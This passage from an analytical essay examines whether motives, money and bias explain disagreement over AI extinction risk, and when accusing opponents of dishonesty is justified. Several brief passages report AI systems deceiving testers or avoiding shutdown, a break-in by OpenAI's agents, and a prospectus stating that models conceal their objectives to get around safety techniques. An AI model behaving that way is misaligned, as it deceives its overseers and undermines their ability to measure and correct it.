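Academic critics rarely gain much when an AI company's share price rises, but some have said publicly for years that the danger is imaginary, and changing their minds would be embarrassing. Those who study AI's present harms also compete with safety researchers for money and attention. If reputation keeps critics sceptical, those who have published their views should change their minds less than colleagues who agreed with them in private, but nobody seems to have tested this. People who have publicly said the risk is high face the same pressure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also find it embarrassing to lower their estimate to 2%.

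Superforecasters are a useful comparison because their reputation depends more on accuracy than on any particular view of AI. They still gave very low estimates of extinction risk. They have since revised other AI forecasts upward, so they do not seem determined to defend their earlier views.

Social pressure can matter even without money at stake. Kahan and colleagues point out that an ordinary citizen's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but a citizen can lose friends and standing by holding an opinion their group rejects. A researcher's p(doom) likewise has almost no effect on whether a catastrophe happens, but colleagues notice it at once. This pressure would pull people toward their own group's opinion, whatever it was. It could help explain why groups keep disagreeing, but it doesn't show which group is mistaken.

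### What sponsorship does to medical research

Medicine has better data on how money affects findings, because researchers can compare many studies of drugs and devices by who paid for them. In a 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that made such comparisons. Studies with industry sponsors reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

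The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks for bias, and they did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment). The slant must therefore come from something those checks don't cover, perhaps the choice of a weak rival treatment or of which results to publish. None of the scientists involved needs to be fooling himself, because a company can slant the literature by choosing which studies to pay for.

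This suggests that money can have a real effect on AI research and still explain only a small part of the disagreement. A rise from 50% to 64% multiplies the odds by about 1.7. The two groups' final medians in the 2023 collaboration were 20% and 0.12%, and the odds for those differ by a factor of about 200. Producing that gap would take nearly ten shifts of the size found in medicine, all in the same direction.

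The comparison is rough and may understate how much motives can affect estimates of AI risk. A drug trial produces data that limit what its sponsor can claim, whereas much less evidence constrains an estimate for 2100. But pay from AI companies is a poor explanation for this gap, because most of the sceptics were superforecasters who did not earn their living by building AI.

### The letter of July 2026

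On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and over 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

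If money simply made people deny the danger, senior staff with large shareholdings should have been the least likely to sign the letter. Their signatures are therefore evidence against that version of the financial explanation, though weaker evidence than the list of names suggests.

The letter asks for less than some reports implied. CNN said the staff had urged the government to slow AI development, but the letter requests only the means to do so later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to don't want a pause. The signatories also didn't have to defy their employers. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI supports work on such tools. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief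 executive, said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

Warnings can also benefit the companies, because a product that might endanger humanity sounds powerful, and investors like powerful products. According to Business Today, an MIT Technology Review analysis accepts that this incentive exists but argues that it probably doesn't explain the warnings, since telling the public that your product could be catastrophic is not an obvious way to sell it. Rules that applied to everyone could also help the leading companies by holding back their rivals.

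Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by continuing at full speed, whatever the others do, yet all might prefer that everyone slow down. A selfish company would therefore have good reason to ask for common rules if it believed AI was dangerous, and much less reason if it thought AI harmless, unless it expected the rules to hurt its competitors more than itself.

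The letter is stronger evidence that the staff were sincerely worried if unworried staff would have been unlikely to sign it. Suppose there was a 60% chance they would sign if they were worried and a 5% chance if they were not. The likelihood ratio would be 12, enough to raise a 50% belief that they were worried to 92%. If the companies' approval raised the chance that unworried staff would sign to 30%, the ratio would fall to 2 and the belief would rise to only 67%. These percentages are invented, but they show why it matters who helped write the letter.

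If someone says that money explains both why employees keep quiet and why they speak out, their theory fits anything employees do, so employees' behaviour can't be evidence for it.

The signatories' own comments may be more revealing than the shared text, because they go beyond what the companies endorsed. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that people must coordinate to survive it. But the signatories chose to sign, and we can't infer what most employees think without knowing how many refused.

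*The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* reports that people find political sources more persuasive when their claims go against their known leaning. This is sensible if the source stands to lose something by speaking out. By that standard, a letter described in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* is better evidence that pay doesn't determine what people say. The signatories demanded limits on military AI while their employers were reportedly negotiating for a government arrangement that Anthropic had turned down. Their letter was about military use, though, not extinction.

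Pay can also keep people silent without changing what they believe. In a 2024 open letter, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. The Hill reported that six of them withheld their names. If such pressure is common, company staff are more worried than their public statements suggest, and an observer who blames motivated reasoning mistakes withheld concerns for biased beliefs.

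The 2026 letter includes the belief that no company can slow down alone and stay competitive. This belief would be convenient for the signatories whether or not it is true, because anyone who accepts it can regard AI as a danger to humanity and keep working at an AI company with a clear conscience. It is also a reasonable description of a competitive market, so its convenience doesn't show that it is wrong.

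### Seeing bias in other people

A further difficulty is that people tend to think they are less biased than others. For their 2002 paper *The Bias Blind Spot*, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described common biases to people and asked how much each one affected them and how much it affected others. The participants rated themselves as less biased than the average American, their classmates in a seminar, or fellow travellers at an airport.

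In a follow-up study, researchers told participants who had just rated themselves as better than average how people's tendency to do this could have affected their ratings. The participants still insisted that the ratings were accurate and objective. In a final study, people took a test and then judged how valid it was. They saw bias in other people's self-serving verdicts on the test, but not in their own.

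If Kunda's account of motivated reasoning is right, a wish affects which memories come to mind and when a person stops checking. Someone who looks inward will then find only memories and reasons, not the wish's influence on them. Other people's interests are easier to see than their reasoning, so what seems like judgement to the person doing it looks like bias to others. A researcher who sincerely reports finding no bias in himself therefore provides very little evidence that he is unbiased, because a biased researcher would report the same.

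The blind spot affects this dispute because it is easy to use the psychology of bias selectively. A concerned researcher can attribute a sceptic's low estimate to stock options, and a sceptic can attribute the researcher's high estimate to a need for meaning, without either needing new evidence about AI. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan says that research on the subject ought to make people humble, unless motivated reasoning leads them to see it only in those who disagree with them.

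### How rivals tested a charge of rigidity

Psychologists have long accused one political side or the other of ignoring evidence. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested this charge in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*. Members of their team had published evidence for three different views: that conservatives are more rigid, that both sides are equally rigid, and that people at the extremes are the most rigid.

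The team began by listing 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity and rejecting any that a member considered flawed or slanted. The only measure everyone accepted was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. The team then tried out statements and sources on 2,012 people. It chose political claims in matched pairs, such as that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. It also chose sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally, which makes it harder to attribute a difference between the two groups to distrust of the source.

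In the two main studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of such claims from 0 to 100, read evidence for them, and then rated the claims again. The researcher who did the analysis had not published first-authored work supporting any of the three views.

| | Average move toward the evidence, liberals | Average move toward the evidence, conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 20.4 points | 17.7 points |
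| Study 2 | 14.7 points | 12.8 points |

Conservatives moved less than liberals, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation in each study. If you picked a liberal and a conservative at random, the liberal would have moved further about 53% of the time. The paper's figure for the combined sample is half as large, about 0.05, probably because the first study had a larger share of conservatives and larger changes on both sides, so combining the studies hides part of the gap. People with more extreme views also moved slightly less than moderates.

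The team agreed on these numbers but acknowledged that they allow different interpretations. People can cite the difference as evidence that conservatives are rigid, because it is consistent, or that the sides are alike, because it is small. The team had chosen not to set a minimum effect in advance. Anyone who copies the method for AI should set one, or each camp will be able to claim that the result supports its view.

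The study also doesn't show why people changed their views as little as they did. Someone may hold firm because a belief is comforting or because years of experience support it. Bowes and colleagues measured rigidity, and a similar study of AI researchers could show that one camp responds less to evidence without showing that motivated reasoning is the cause.

### Tests that could separate motive from honest difference

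Researchers could test for motivated reasoning about AI risk by combining matched evidence with the calculation about the alarming report. They would first ask participants how likely they think it is that the risk is high, and how likely a certain kind of study is to be reliable. They would then describe an invented study, such as one on whether AI systems deceive their testers, with a randomly chosen alarming or reassuring result. The sceptic in the earlier example should reduce trust in an alarming study from 50% to 17%. If sceptics as a group reduced it to 5%, while treating reassuring studies as the arithmetic requires, their priors would not explain the extra drop. The same test would apply to concerned researchers and reassuring results. Field's survey randomly assigned people different readings, but not opposite results from the same study.

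Comparing what people say in private and in public would also help. Researchers could survey a company's staff, telling a random half that their answers will be published under their names and promising the other half anonymity. A large difference between the two groups' answers would show that employees censor themselves, so their public statements would be poor evidence of what they had persuaded themselves to believe.

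Another survey could ask staff at each major company which company is most likely to cause a catastrophe. If employees everywhere named a rival and considered their own employer the safest, most of them would have to be wrong. This would be strong evidence of a shared error, but it would not prove that pay caused it, because people also choose to work where they think the safety work is best.

To find out whether funding changes beliefs, someone would have to vary it at random. An AI safety funder with more good applicants than it can fund could choose among them by lottery. But the winners would then spend a year studying the risk, and what they learned might change their minds for good reasons. So the funder could promise a random half of the winners five years of support whatever they concluded, and require the other half to apply for renewal each year. If those who had to reapply later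 gave higher estimates of the risk, the need for the next grant would be the likely cause. An AI company could run a similar experiment by randomly paying bonuses in shares or cash, but it has little incentive to do so.

No published study of AI researchers seems to have done any of this. The surveys compare people who chose their own jobs, so they can't distinguish beliefs that a job produced from beliefs that led someone to take it.

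A partial test for motivated reasoning is already under way, although nobody designed it as one. In 2023 the 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration wrote down how far each of several possible events by 2030 would change their estimates of AI risk. As the outcomes become known, the Forecasting Research Institute could ask them for new estimates and compare the actual changes with the predicted ones. Someone who moved as far as predicted after welcome news, but hardly at all after unwelcome news, could not attribute the difference to their prior, because their 2023 answers already took it into account. With 22 people, the test would detect only a very large bias, and the institute would have to ask soon after each outcome, before other news also changed their estimates.

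## When is it justified to call an opponent irrational or dishonest?

An expert can give a wrong estimate of AI risk after careful, honest work, because the evidence is thin. Critics on every side still accuse their opponents of childish thinking, recklessness or insincerity, sometimes in the same sentence. Each accusation needs its own evidence, because proving one may not support the others.

### Five different charges

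Suppose a scientist at an AI company publicly puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and a critic objects. The critic could mean any of these:

| Charge | What the critic claims | Evidence the charge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | The evidence supports a higher figure | Reasons to think the risk is higher |
| Careless | She skipped a check that a competent person would have made | The particular check, and proof that she could have made it |
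| Self-deceived | She wanted a low figure, and this shaped her reasoning without her noticing | A double standard for welcome and unwelcome evidence that her prior beliefs don't explain |
| Indifferent to truth | She would have said 1% whatever the evidence showed | Claims that change with the audience, and no interest in correcting them |
| Lying | She believes the risk is not 1% but wants others to think it is | A record of what she believed when she spoke |

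Whether a statement is a lie depends on whether the speaker believes it, not on whether it is true. If a scientist says the risk is 1%, as the evidence supports, but privately believes it is 20%, she has deceived the public with an accurate number. A critic therefore needs separate evidence that she lied and that the risk is high.

In *On Bullshit* (1986), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true as long as it serves them. An executive who promises investors a cure for every disease and warns legislators about extinction may sincerely believe both, since a very powerful technology could plausibly do either. The charge of bullshitting would be stronger if he kept repeating a figure after a colleague had shown him that it was wrong.

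"Irrational" usually means careless or self-deceived, but it also has a stricter sense, in which a person's own beliefs or choices conflict. Outsiders can check for this without knowing how large the risk is. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 5% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity has made an error, because the second outcome includes the first. But an engineer who fears extinction and still builds AI has not necessarily contradicted himself. He may put the risk at 20% if a careless rival builds it first and 15% if his own company does. His choice would then follow from his beliefs, and a critic would have to show that those beliefs are wrong.

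### Why a motive does not refute an argument

In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis invented a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that nobody needs to refute an opponent, because it is enough to assume that he is wrong and explain how he became so silly. Lewis called this habit Bulverism.

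C. S. Lewis compared accusing an opponent of bias to a dispute over a bank balance. If a man works through his accounts and concludes that he is rich, a friend who suspects wishful thinking can't find out whether he is right by studying his psychology. The friend has to check the arithmetic. If the total is wrong, psychology may then explain the error.

Bulverism is a form of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim only by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is poor evidence about benzene, but chemists had other ways to test the idea.

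Some attacks on a speaker are still fair, because an attack is relevant to the extent that the claim rests on trust in the speaker. Douglas Walton's *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998) discusses a parent who smokes and tells a child that smoking is unhealthy. The parent's smoking doesn't refute the medical evidence, but the child may reasonably wonder how seriously the parent takes the advice. In court, a lawyer may question a witness's honesty because the jury has only the witness's word for what he saw.

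Carlsmith published each step of his argument about power-seeking AI, so his employer's interest in the subject has no bearing on whether the steps are sound. When an executive says that unpublished tests found nothing alarming, outsiders can't check the claim, so the executive's shares in the company are relevant to whether they should believe it. A p(doom) often falls between these cases, because the person giving it can publish reasons, but others must partly trust that person's judgement about how much weight the reasons deserve.

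### What an interested expert's word is worth

Suppose an impartial expert says "low risk" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 10% of the time when it is high. The likelihood ratio is 90/10, or 9. An expert with a financial stake might say "low risk" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high, a ratio of 1.5.

| Who says "low risk" | If risk is low | If risk is high | Likelihood ratio | Listener's credence in low risk, starting from 50% |
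|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial expert | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| Interested expert | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Expert equally likely to be either | 90% | 35% | 2.6 | 72% |

The expert's financial stake makes the reassurance much weaker evidence that the risk is low, but it is still slight evidence. The reassurance would be a sign of danger only if the expert gave it more often when the risk was high, as a company might if it stayed quiet until something went wrong. If the company issued reassurances 20% of the time when its systems were safe and 50% of the time when they weren't, a reassurance would lower a listener's credence in safety from 50% to 29%. A critic would need to find this pattern in the company's record, since a financial interest alone doesn't imply it.

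A warning from the same interested expert is stronger evidence than a reassurance. The expert says "high risk" 40% of the time when the risk is high and 10% of the time when it isn't, so a warning favours high risk by a likelihood ratio of 4. This assumes that the expert gains from reassuring people. If alarm helped to sell the product, listeners should discount the warnings instead.

Testimony can also mislead even when every expert is honest. Suppose a company privately consults five impartial experts, who judge independently and are each right 90% of the time, and publishes the opinion of one who says "low risk". If the risk is low, the company will almost certainly find such an expert. If the risk is high, the chance that at least one of the five errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The published opinion therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, instead of the 9 it would have if the company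 had consulted only one expert. It would be wrong to accuse the published expert of corruption, because the company's selection made the opinion misleading.

### Do companies talk about extinction to attract recruits?

In September 2026, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, dismissed the arguments for AI doom as "sci-fi". Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* quotes him as adding that they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking" and tempt AI companies because they help recruit certain people.

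He makes several charges at once. He accuses his opponents of error when he says their arguments fail, and of carelessness when he calls their thinking childish. His remark about recruitment suggests that companies have a reason to repeat the arguments whether or not they are true, which is close to what Frankfurt describes as indifference to truth. Few readers would mind if a warning resembled science fiction, provided it was correct. But he gives no reasons in the quotation for thinking the arguments fail, and the other charges can't replace those reasons.

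The recruitment claim is plausible. According to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety. But sincere and cynical warnings would both attract worried researchers, so success in recruiting them is hardly evidence of insincerity. Internal messages showing that managers chose the warnings for their effect on applicants, without caring whether they were accurate, would be much better evidence.

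Guerrero-Saade sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, which gives him some knowledge of the company and a tie to it. His remark criticises companies like the one he advises. His seat on the council would matter more if he were reporting something he had seen at OpenAI.

Other sceptics suspect that the warnings are a sales pitch, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru made a related charge in 2023, calling the extinction narrative a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI. Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that such talk had increased investment and found none. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT led to both the investment and the worry.

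One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Readers can check the reasoning, so his job doesn't count against it. The argument is still limited, because investment figures would not show that an executive had tried to raise money by frightening people if the attempt failed.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that chief executives may exploit talk of danger, but say this has no bearing on how smart machines would behave. They also write that they and other researchers gave such warnings years before the companies existed, which is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear but doesn't show why they repeat it now.

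Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, offered a gentler explanation in September 2026. He told CNN, in the story that Scripps News carried, that programmers feel they have brought something to life, and that it is easy to see why they "have been seduced" into predicting limitless progress. This charge of self-deception would be Bulverism if Lin used it to show that the predictions are wrong. It also doesn't explain concern about AI risk well. People who build AI in industry presumably have this feeling as often as anyone, yet in Field's small survey they were far more likely than safety researchers to call the risks overstated.

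### Is the extinction claim impossible to test?

Heidy Khlaaf objected, also in September 2026, that scientific claims have to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". She was criticising a method of reasoning, so she was alleging an error. The objection becomes an accusation about a person only if he knows that nothing could change his mind and presents the claim as science anyway.

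She is right about some versions of the claim. No study of laboratories or supply chains could refute the claim that a superintelligence would find methods beyond human imagination. But a prediction that AI will kill everyone within ten years will be proved false if anyone is still alive then, though survival would be only weak evidence against an estimate like Hubinger's.

People can check some consequences of the theory behind the prediction before they can check the prediction itself. If training tends to produce systems with goals of their own, testers should find more attempts to deceive them or avoid shutdown as models improve. Suppose a believer treats such findings as confirmation but doesn't lower his estimate when careful tests find nothing, because a clever AI would hide its goals. The critic then has evidence of irrationality in the strict sense.

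In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's book is unfalsifiable. They have an obvious reason to want the book to be wrong, because critics had been telling them that their work would destroy the world. However, readers don't need to trust the three men's motives, because anyone can check the book for predictions that could fail.

### Are executives more afraid than they admit?

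Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, in posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

This accuses them of not being candid, which may or may not amount to lying. An executive does not contradict herself if she tells a newspaper that her company takes the risks seriously and tells a colleague that she is terrified. But if she told the newspaper that the risk was below 1% and the colleague that it was 30%, one of the statements would be insincere. Coxon's posts did not allege anything so specific.

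People can also have an innocent reason to speak mildly. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes incrementalists, who think a moderate approach keeps relations open with academia, industry and government. Soares and Yudkowsky's institute believes that the public is tired of careful phrasing and might respond to a blunt warning. Choosing mild words is a tactical decision, but it becomes deception if the speaker intends listeners to conclude that the danger is smaller than the speaker believes, even if each sentence is literally true.

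Coxon named nobody and published no private messages, so this charge rests on his word, which makes his interests relevant. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He kept his shares in OpenAI. At Stanford on 9 November he called them "blood money" but said he liked money. After people ridiculed him online, he promised to donate the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

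Giving up the Anthropic shares was costly, which is good evidence that he believes his warning. The OpenAI shares are harder to interpret. They give him a motive to exaggerate if talk of doom raises the company's value, and to keep quiet if it lowers it. People disagree about which is true. His delay in promising to give them away may make him look inconsistent, but it doesn't affect whether AI is dangerous. He could also be sincere and still have misunderstood what other people told him in private.

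Two colleagues supported part of his account. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, and Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as International Business Times Australia reports. These public statements are evidence that senior staff are worried, and they also show that some staff don't hide it. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* points out that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said on the record that AI could lead to human extinction. Coxon wrote "many", so a few outspoken leaders don't refute him, but they make it harder to accuse the industry of a general cover-up.

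He also qualifies his best-known sentence in his posts. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone, but also that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If he is right about OpenAI, his claim about the people building AI is too broad.

Coxon and Guerrero-Saade accuse the industry of opposite things. One thinks companies play the danger down, and the other thinks they have a reason to play it up. Both could be right about different people, or about one company that plays the danger up when recruiting but plays it down to journalists.

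### Why do the companies keep building?

On 5 October 2026 Coxon told the New York City Council that the companies are "being extremely reckless given the stakes", according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). Recklessness is a charge about conduct. Unlike a careless person, who fails to notice a danger, a reckless person sees it and goes ahead, so someone can be reckless with accurate beliefs.

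To support his charge that AI labs are gambling with people's lives, Coxon cited the July break-in by OpenAI's agents and a culture of releasing products first and fixing them later. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence also supports the charge. But Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that he was worried about what competitive pressure would lead to. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon never called the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate for the pressure it is under.

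Coxon therefore mainly objects that Anthropic continues without a solution. Whether that is reckless depends on how large the danger is and whether one company could reduce it by stopping. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% will reject the charge of recklessness without disputing any of Coxon's facts.

Coxon also described what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pushing ahead. This is closer to a charge of self-deception, and one could test it against a company's own records. If staff repeatedly forecast that rivals would advance faster than they actually did, and used those forecasts to argue for speed, the charge would have some support.

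In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares consider the more cynical explanation that company leaders assume someone else will build superintelligence anyway, so they might as well get rich before they die. Yudkowsky and Soares think such explanations often oversimplify human psychology, though this one may contain some truth. They do not accuse the leaders of lying there. They also report warning Sam Altman and Elon Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI, and advising Dario Amodei against scaling AI up. By their account, then, these three leaders had heard the argument, but they could have honestly rejected it.

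The question of why people would build something that will kill them arises only for readers who already think it will. For everyone else, the simpler explanation is that most of the builders think they will probably survive. Even Amodei, who puts the risk at 10% to 25%, thinks survival is much more likely than not.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, a sceptic, calls the leaders "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably" in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. Being strange is weak evidence of being unreasonable. To support the charge, a critic would have to point to decisions that made no sense given the leaders' own aims and information. If the decisions look foolish only to someone who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, the dispute is still about whether it is one.

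### Should one presume good faith?

People are bad at detecting lies, which is one reason to presume good faith. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) and found that, on average, people labelled 47% of lies and 39% of true statements as lies. Someone is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to seem dishonest when lying as when telling the truth. If one public estimate in twenty were a lie, an estimate that seemed dishonest would have a 6% chance of being a lie, up from 5%.

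False accusations also do harm. If critics accuse an honest researcher of lying, she has little reason to keep explaining her views, and they lose the chance to find out where they disagree with her. Accusing her of self-deception does similar damage, because she can't disprove it through introspection.

Zack M. Davis, who writes on LessWrong, takes the opposite position in his 2023 essay *Assume Bad Faith*. He argues that hidden motives are so common that it makes little sense to treat them as a rare offence or to refuse to talk to someone who has them. He thinks people should expect hidden motives and answer the arguments anyway.

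When the evidence is public, a critic who follows Davis's advice will behave much like one who presumes good faith, since both will discuss the argument. The two approaches differ when listeners can't check a claim. Someone who presumes good faith may accept a company's summary of its safety tests, while someone who follows Davis will ask for the data. Asking is better if the data are available, and it needn't insult anyone, because auditors examine the accounts of honest companies too. If the data must stay secret, the listener has to estimate how reliable the company is, and neither approach provides that estimate.

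Scott Alexander's 2018 essay *Conflict vs. Mistake* draws a related contrast. Mistake theorists treat politics like medicine, where doctors may disagree about a diagnosis but all want the patient to recover. Conflict theorists treat politics as a struggle between groups with different interests, in which debate settles little. Alexander leans towards mistake theory.

People can agree about the danger of human extinction and still have opposed interests, even though extinction seems an ideal subject for mistake theory because almost nobody would gain from it. Suppose everyone accepted that racing ahead would add two percentage points to the risk of extinction and make a company's owners enormously rich. The owners might accept the gamble, while people who would share the danger but not the money might refuse. Neither side would need to be mistaken or dishonest, and more evidence about AI wouldn't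 end the conflict. Gebru's complaint about investors is partly about this kind of conflict, so evidence about the level of risk is only a partial answer to it.

### When does silence do harm?

Presuming good faith protects honest people, but it also protects liars, which harms the people who rely on them. A legislator deciding whether to allow a new model can't repeat the company's tests. If an employee knows that the company hid a failed test and stays silent out of politeness, the legislator will decide based on false information.

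How sure an accuser should be depends on whether a false accusation or silence about a real lie would do more harm. If a false public accusation would do four times as much harm as silence, one should accuse only when the chance of a lie is above 80%. If silence would do four times as much harm, a chance above 20% is enough. An official who can investigate privately needs less evidence than someone about to publish a name, because a mistaken private inquiry does less damage than a mistaken public accusation.

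When a speaker has made two conflicting statements, a critic can publish both with their dates and ask the speaker to explain. This is often better than staying silent or accusing the speaker, because it informs the public without making a claim about the speaker's mind. It also lets an honest speaker say that she changed her estimate or was answering a different question.

When an accusation names nobody, honest people fall under suspicion and have no particular charge to answer. Coxon's accusation against "many executives" has this problem. He may have wanted to protect private conversations, which is a respectable reason, but he could still have described what a person said in public and in private without naming them, so that readers could see whether the statements conflicted.

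### Documents that can settle a charge

Suppose again that one public estimate in twenty is a lie. Evidence that the speaker owns shares might be 1.5 times as likely if she is lying as if she is honest, which would raise the chance that she is lying from 5% to about 7%. A private message from the same week that gives a very different figure might be 50 times as likely, since honest people seldom write one except as a joke or about another question. That would raise the chance from 5% to about 72%. The ratios are invented, but they show how much stronger a contradictory document can be than a motive as evidence of lying.

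Internal documents can provide evidence of dishonesty, as they did in the tobacco industry. In 1963 the general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that nicotine is addictive. In 1994 the company's chief executive told Congress under oath that he believed it was not. The memo shows that the company's senior staff had long known nicotine was addictive. It doesn't by itself prove what the chief executive believed 31 years later, so accusing him of lying requires evidence about him as well as the firm. In 2006, after examining a much larger record, a federal judge ruled that the major cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades.

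Nobody has published a comparable record from an AI company about extinction risk. The most important public document so far is the prospectus that Anthropic released on 26 October 2026, before selling shares on the stock market. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns in the prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. Anthropic also warns there that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

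The warning is evidence against the claim that Anthropic hides the danger, but it reveals less about what the company's leaders believe. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes IPO expert Jay Ritter, who notes that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Investors can sue if a prospectus omits an important risk, so lawyers have reason to include even remote ones. A warning that AI "could" cause extinction is compatible with a private estimate of 0.01% or 50%.

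The prospectus may be more useful as a record of what Anthropic knew at the time. In it, the company states that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If an executive later told a legislature that nobody at Anthropic had foreseen this problem, the legislators could compare that claim with the prospectus.

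## Why is another expert's model hard to judge from outside?

A critic who calls an opponent's reasoning careless has usually read a few pages of it or heard them talk for an hour. The opponent's risk estimate comes from a much larger model made up of definitions, causal beliefs, forecasts and weights. Nobody states their whole model, because people don't notice everything they leave out and some of what they know is hard to put into words.

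### Premises left unsaid

In their podcast study, Koçak and colleagues extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI, and 76% of them depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Some types of premise went unsaid far more often than others:

| Type of premise | Share that speakers left unstated |
|---|---|
| Value | 42.5% |
| Definition | 39.7% |
| Causal belief | 32.3% |
| Current or past fact | 9.1% |
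| Forecast | 4.9% |

Koçak and colleagues suggest that speakers skip values and definitions because they consider them obvious, perhaps wrongly. The analysis traced a dispute between Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman entirely to values, one of which the speaker had left unstated. The two seem at first to disagree about whether AI companions help lonely people, but Huberman accepts that loneliness fell. He doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is the kind of good that matters, so more data on loneliness would not have resolved their dispute.

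Disagreements about existential risk most often come from causal beliefs, and speakers leave about a third of their causal premises unsaid. A typical argument in the study had five premises. If each has a 90% chance of reaching the listener, there is only a 59% chance that all five do. For the longest arguments, which had 15 premises, the chance is 21%.

Listeners usually fill the gaps themselves, as the language models in the study did. But they can easily supply a premise the speaker would reject, and then refute an argument the speaker didn't make.

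### Why speakers don't notice the gaps

People overestimate how much others can tell about their thoughts and feelings. Thomas Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and Victoria Medvec called this the illusion of transparency in a 1998 paper. In one of their experiments, people told lies to a small audience. The liars expected nearly half their listeners to catch them, but only about a quarter did. In another, people tasted five drinks, one of them foul, and tried to keep a neutral face. They predicted that about five in ten observers would be able to identify the foul drink. Fewer than four did, and two would have been right by guessing.

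Those experiments concerned feelings that people were trying to hide. Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral study at Stanford is closer to the problem of explaining an argument. She asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs and predict how often a listener would name the tune. The tappers predicted 50%, but listeners named only 3 out of 120, or 2.5%. The tappers could hear the melody in their heads and found it hard to imagine hearing only the taps.

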